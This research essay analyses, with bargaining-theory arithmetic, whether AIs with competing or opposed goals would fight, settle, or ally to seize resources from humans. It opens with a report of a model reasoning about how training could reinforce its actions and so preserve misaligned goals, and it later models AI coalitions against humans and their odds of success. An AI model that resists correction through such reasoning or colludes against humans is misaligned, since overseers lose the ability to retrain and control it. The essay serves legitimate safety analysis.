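Researchers at the safety lab Apollo Research noticed that GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect future models (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). In some transcripts, it considered that training might reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely later. The tests didn't mention training or future models, and the researchers weren't trying to provoke this reasoning.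 The model seemed to think its developer wanted the goals it was protecting.

This may or may not be loyalty to a company, because "what my developer wants" is ambiguous. It could mean particular things that the developer happens to want, such as honest answers. A model from another company might protect the same things, since companies seem to endorse many of the same values, and the two models would then be aligned on them. The phrase could also mean whatever the developer wants, including victory over its competitors, in which case models from competing companies would be opposed to each other. The behaviour that Højmark and Newman describe fits both meanings, and their examples of what GLM-5.3 considers, such as which actions training might reinforce and what kind of agent it wants to be, don't involve a rival company.

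Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning developed out of reward-seeking and elaborate thinking about the training process, rather than out of loyalty. If so, the model's underlying goal might be closer to "my reward", which models from different companies can usually pursue without conflict.

The report has more on how goals might last than on whose side an AI would take. Højmark and Newman warn that a model could use the same kind of reasoning to keep misaligned goals through training. If two companies' models acquired opposed loyalties, each might behave in ways that kept its developer from training its loyalty away.

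## What difference does it make whether AIs oppose each other or only compete?

Two AIs with opposed loyalties might fight, and so might a paperclip maker and a staple maker that need the same wire. The cases differ in what the AIs could gain by settling instead of fighting.

Suppose two equally strong AIs compete for 100 units of matter, each of which can make one paperclip or one staple. A fight destroys 20 units and gives the winner the other 80. If one AI wants only paperclips and the other wants only staples, each gets an average of 40 units from a fight and 50 from an even split, so both do better by splitting.

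This is a simple version of the bargaining model of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two states that can either divide $100 or each pay $20 for an even chance of winning it all. War is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the model to humans and AIs, using an example where war destroys a fifth of the resources.

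Now suppose that each AI loses *d* for every unit the other makes. The values to each AI become:

- **Even split:** 50 − 50*d* = 50(1 − *d*)
- **Fight:** half of 80 minus half of 80*d* = 40(1 − *d*)
- **Gain from splitting:** 10(1 − *d*)

| Loss per unit the other makes (*d*) | Even split | Fight | Gain from splitting | Shares that both prefer to a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (same goal) | 100 | 80 | 20 | Any |
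| 0 (indifferent goals) | 50 | 40 | 10 | Between 40 and 60 units |
| 0.5 | 25 | 20 | 5 | Between about 47 and 53 units |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Between about 49.5 and 50.5 units |
| 1 (exact opposites) | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 2 | −50 | −40 | −10 | None |

When *d* is 0.5, the goals have a cosine similarity of −0.8, but splitting still yields half of the original gain. AIs with strongly opposed goals can therefore still make a deal, though they have to agree on a division much closer to the middle.

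When *d* is above 1, each AI hates the other's product more than it likes its own. Both prefer a fight to an even split, because the fight destroys some of the matter. Extra matter makes an even split worse. With 200 units and a *d* of 2, it would be worth −100 to each. Both AIs would do much better by agreeing that neither will make anything, which is worth 0 to each.

### Why does only exact opposition rule out every deal?

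At *d* = 1, one AI's utility is paperclips minus staples and the other's is staples minus paperclips. The two utilities always add up to zero, so any change that helps one AI hurts the other by the same amount. They can't both gain by making less of both products, destroying matter or drawing lots.

In *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024) call a game adversarial if the two players rank every pair of outcomes in opposite orders, including outcomes that depend on chance. They prove that a game is adversarial only when one player's utility function is the negative of the other's, apart from the choice of scale and zero point. If two AIs' goals are not exact opposites in this sense, some change of outcome would help one AI without harming the other.

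It also matters how each side ranks outcomes that depend on chance. Tomasik's ecologists and animal welfarists rank a total victory for the ecologists, a compromise and a total victory for the welfarists in opposite orders, but both prefer the compromise to a coin toss between the two victories.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a settlement will beat a fight. If fighting destroyed nothing, the paperclip and staple makers would each value a fight at 50, the same as an even split. A war on Earth that decided who got the distant galaxies might come close to this, because the losses could be tiny compared with the galaxies. So the gain of 10 units depends on the assumption that a fight destroys a fifth of everything.

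### What if each extra unit matters less?

An AI with diminishing returns gets less value from each extra unit of matter than from the one before. Suppose each AI's utility is the square root of the number of its own products. An even split is worth about 7.1 to each AI, and a fight is worth only 4.5. Each would accept any share above 20 units, so they could agree on any division between 20–80 and 80–20. Even if the fight destroyed nothing, each would accept as little as 25 units to avoid the risk of getting none. Fearon makes the same point about states that dislike risk.

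Diminishing returns also make unequal divisions easier to accept. Forethought imagines a case where most people want a future that is good by ordinary standards, while a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

A paperclip maximiser, as writers usually describe it, values its billionth paperclip as much as its first. Forethought considers large gains from trade between goals like that unlikely. The main exception is when the same resources can serve both goals, as when a society is both very happy and very wise. If each piece of wire could be bent into something that counted as both a paperclip and a staple, each AI could have 100.

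Some agents might have increasing returns, though Tomasik thinks they are rare. He gives the example of an agent that thinks a happy brain twice the size is worth four times as much. If both AIs valued matter this way, an even split would be worth 2,500 to each and a fight 3,200, so both would rather fight. Drawing lots for all 100 units would be better still, worth 5,000 to each on average. According to Fearon, Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid costly wars. But as Clifton points out, once the draw is over, the loser has no reason to give up the prize unless something binds it to the result. Powell (2006) argues more generally that wars over things that can't be divided really result from the inability to make binding promises.

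Diminishing returns don't help exact opponents. If one AI's utility is the square root of the number of paperclips minus the square root of the number of staples, and the other's is the reverse, their utilities still add up to zero.

### Why might resource rivals fight anyway?

If AIs that only compete for matter nearly always have a deal that both prefer to fighting, competition alone doesn't explain why they would fight. Fearon argues that rational states fight mainly because they have private information that they have reason to misrepresent, or because they can't commit to a bargain. Clifton adds that agents can make commitments that turn out to be incompatible.

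Private information can make both sides too confident. The paperclip and staple makers would each reject an even split if each thought it had more than a 62.5% chance of winning. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a larger share. Opposition makes this problem much worse. When *d* is 0.5, each would prefer a fight if it thought its chance of winning was above about 54%, and when *d* is 0.9, the threshold falls to a little under 51%. Clifton says that spite and similar preferences generally have this effect, because they leave fewer outcomes that the agents would both choose over conflict.

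Even AIs that know each other's exact strength may be unable to trust each other. Suppose that a surprise attack wins 80% of the time. An AI that attacks a peaceful rival can then expect 64, and the rival can expect 16. If both keep the peace, each gets 50, and if both attack, each gets 40. Each AI therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither AI dislikes what the other makes.

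A shift in power can have the same result. Suppose A and B contest 100 units every year for ten years. A fight destroys 20 units once, and the winner takes everything from then on. A's chance of winning is 50% this year but will fall to 10% next year.

1. An even split for all ten years would give each AI 500 units. A fight this year is worth 490, so both prefer the split.
2. From next year, B could expect 792 of the remaining 900 units by fighting. It would have no reason to accept the 450 that it had promised to be content with.
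3. A can therefore hope for at most this year's 100 units and 108 more later. It does better by fighting now.

If B could commit to the even split, neither would fight. Fearon therefore attributes preventive wars to the inability to commit rather than to the change in power itself. Goldstein expects this to be a serious problem between humans and AIs because AIs' abilities may grow quickly and in sudden jumps. The same problem could arise between two AIs if one company was about to release a much stronger model.

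Binding promises can cause fights too. Each AI might commit to accepting no less than 55 of 100 units, expecting the other to settle for 45. An AI that was still free to choose would accept either demand, but the two demands add up to 110 units. Clifton notes that better ways to make promises credible don't solve this problem, since an AI may have to commit before it knows what others have committed to.

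Clifton gives several reasons to expect conflict between AIs, even though they may eventually be better than people at showing what they intend and keeping to it. Early AIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they learn to make trustworthy agreements, and an AI that took the time to make itself easier to understand might fall behind its rivals. Very complex AIs might also be unable to prove how willing they are to fight.

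AIs that learned from the same human data might find it easier to limit a war with each other, even if the concepts they share also give them opposed goals. Goldstein argues that enemies often limit wars by relying on obvious stopping places, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does, while a side that limits it alone gets 0 and its opponent gets 0.3. Limiting the war therefore makes sense for a side only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Goldstein worries that humans and AIs will have few such stopping places in common, but two AIs that share human concepts may have more.

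### Are a paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser mortal enemies?

A more pessimistic view is that two AIs must fight until one is destroyed, even if their goals are indifferent to each other. Only one of them can turn the whole universe into the thing it wants, so each is a permanent obstacle to the other. The same would be true of two AIs that wanted different colours of paperclip, and perhaps of two versions of the same model.

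Two AIs that want the same matter can't both have all of it, but they can divide it. A paperclip maximiser would rather have half the universe for certain than a 40% chance of all of it, so it might not go to war for the other AI's half, even though it would like to have it.

However, this reply is much less comforting to a weak AI. Suppose that a strong AI had a 99% chance of winning and a fight would destroy only one unit. The strong AI would expect about 98 units from a fight and the weak one about 1. They could still agree on a peaceful division, but the weak AI would get no more than 2 units. If one AI eventually became powerful enough to remove the other while losing almost nothing, the weaker one would get little more from peace than from defeat. If the weak AI saw this coming, it would have the same reason as A to attack early.

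So the pessimistic view doesn't follow from AIs having different goals, but it could be right about AIs that can't make lasting agreements. Directly opposed AIs could usually still reach a settlement, but it would be harder to reach and worth less.

Losing is also worse under direct opposition. A paperclip maker that only competes ends up with no paperclips if it loses, and nothing its rival makes can leave it worse off. An AI with a *d* of 0.5 ends up with −40, because it also dislikes the 80 staples. An AI could also threaten to make things purely because its opponent hates them. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals but threatens to mistreat them unless Bob, who does, gives her what she wants. It warns that even a small risk that someone will carry out such threats could destroy much of the value of a future in which groups bargain.

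### Would different goals prevent an alliance?

The same arithmetic applies to an alliance between misaligned AIs. Suppose humans hold 80 units of matter and two AIs with indifferent goals hold 10 each. If the AIs join forces to seize everything, the conflict destroys 20 units. Each AI ends up with 40 units if they succeed and nothing if they fail.

Each AI gains on average if the attempt has more than a 25% chance of success. The AIs don't have to want the same thing, or even trust each other much. If they expected to fight each other afterwards and destroy another 20 units, each could still expect 30 units from a successful attempt, so each would gain on average if the chance of success was above about 33%. Rival colonial empires often fought each other but still took land from the same peoples.

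One argument for expecting AIs to ally with each other is that they may communicate faster and more precisely with each other than with humans. Each AI might prefer an alliance with humans on some terms, but the AIs could finish negotiating with each other before humans could make an offer.

Carlsmith takes the possibility seriously, but thinks some writers, Yudkowsky in particular, assume too quickly that all the important AIs would unite against humans. Yudkowsky usually has in mind AIs vastly more capable than people. Carlsmith is less sure about AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, running on neural networks like today's in a world that humans still control. Such AIs might be unable to change themselves to make their promises reliable, or to check whether another AI had done so. He also notes that humans would start with many forms of power, which in the example would lower the chance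 of success.

Deals between earlier and later AIs have a further problem. If one AI did a favour for a later model, the later model would benefit before it had to give anything back. Carlsmith notes that it would then be free to break the deal.

An AI that seeks allies also risks being reported. Clever people could perhaps overpower everyone else together, but they have no common purpose, and any of them might warn the intended victims. If an AI had to recruit ten others and each had an independent 10% chance of exposing the plan, the plan would have only a 35% chance of staying secret. Copies of one model would act much less independently, so they might all join or all refuse.

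Direct opposition between the AIs would weaken an alliance but wouldn't necessarily prevent it. If each loses *d* for every unit the other makes, the required chance of success stays at 25% as long as *d* is below 1, because opposition reduces the value of what they already have and the value of the prize in the same proportion. But each AI gains less from success as *d* rises, and nothing from an equal split if their goals are exact opposites, so the effort of organising the alliance or the risk of betrayal could easily outweigh the benefit.

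### Where would humans stand?

According to the argument from random goals, an AI would care about neither humans' projects nor other AIs', so it would have no more reason to side with another AI than with us. In the example, both AIs would target humans because humans hold most of the matter. If one AI later held 80 units, the other AI and humans would have the same reason to combine against it.

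Humans could also offer a deal. If the AIs' joint attempt had a 50% chance of success, it would be worth 20 units to each AI and would leave humans with 40 on average. Humans could give each AI slightly more than 20 units and still keep nearly 60, so all three parties would be better off. AIs whose goals are indifferent to ours could therefore remain at peace with us if everyone can rely on the agreement.

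Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law gives humans and AIs no such assurance. In their models, each side's best strategy is to permanently disempower or destroy the other, even though both would suffer heavy losses. They propose letting AIs make contracts and hold property, as corporations do. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AIs might respect human property even if they could easily take it, because once AIs began to seize property, each would have to worry that it might be next. He compares this to the US, where 49 states could in principle change the law to seize Alaska's wealth of roughly $1 trillion.

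This protects humans only if AIs regard an attack on human property as a threat to their own. European settlers often took land from native peoples while keeping property rights secure among themselves. AIs might similarly respect each other's property but not that of humans.

Property rights also work better for AIs that only compete for resources than for AIs that directly oppose each other, because those rights would protect what one AI makes even when the other objects to it. Opposed AIs would need a contract that limits what each can do with its own property.

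If AIs instead build their goals from human concepts, they may care about what humans do with their matter. Suppose an AI in the three-party example values each unit of matter that humans hold at *h* and each unit of its own product at 1.

| Value of a unit in human hands (*h*) | Chance of success needed to join an alliance against humans |
|---|---|
| −0.25 | 17% |
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 31% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
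| 0.375 or more | None is high enough |

An AI can leave us alone without sharing all our values, but it has to value what we would actually do. A little goodwill towards humans has more effect when the AIs oppose each other. If *h* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.5, the required chance rises from 31% to 42%, because each AI would replace human projects that it likes with some AI projects that it dislikes.

Humans also disagree with each other, so *h* could differ from person to person, and a conflict need not set AIs against humans. An AI that wanted to preserve wilderness might side with the ecologists, and one that wanted to end the suffering of wild animals might side with the welfarists. The main conflict could then be between two mixed groups of humans and AIs. If most AIs leaned the same way, as present models do on many American political questions, they might support one human faction against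 another.

This could turn out better for humans than the random-goals view predicts, or much worse. An indifferent AI might kill people to get their matter, but it would have no reason to make them suffer as an end in itself. If two AIs disagreed about how people should live, neither could get what it wanted by leaving people alone. Even an AI that cared about people could put them in danger, because a rival might threaten them to extract concessions from it, just as Alice threatens the animals that Bob cares about.
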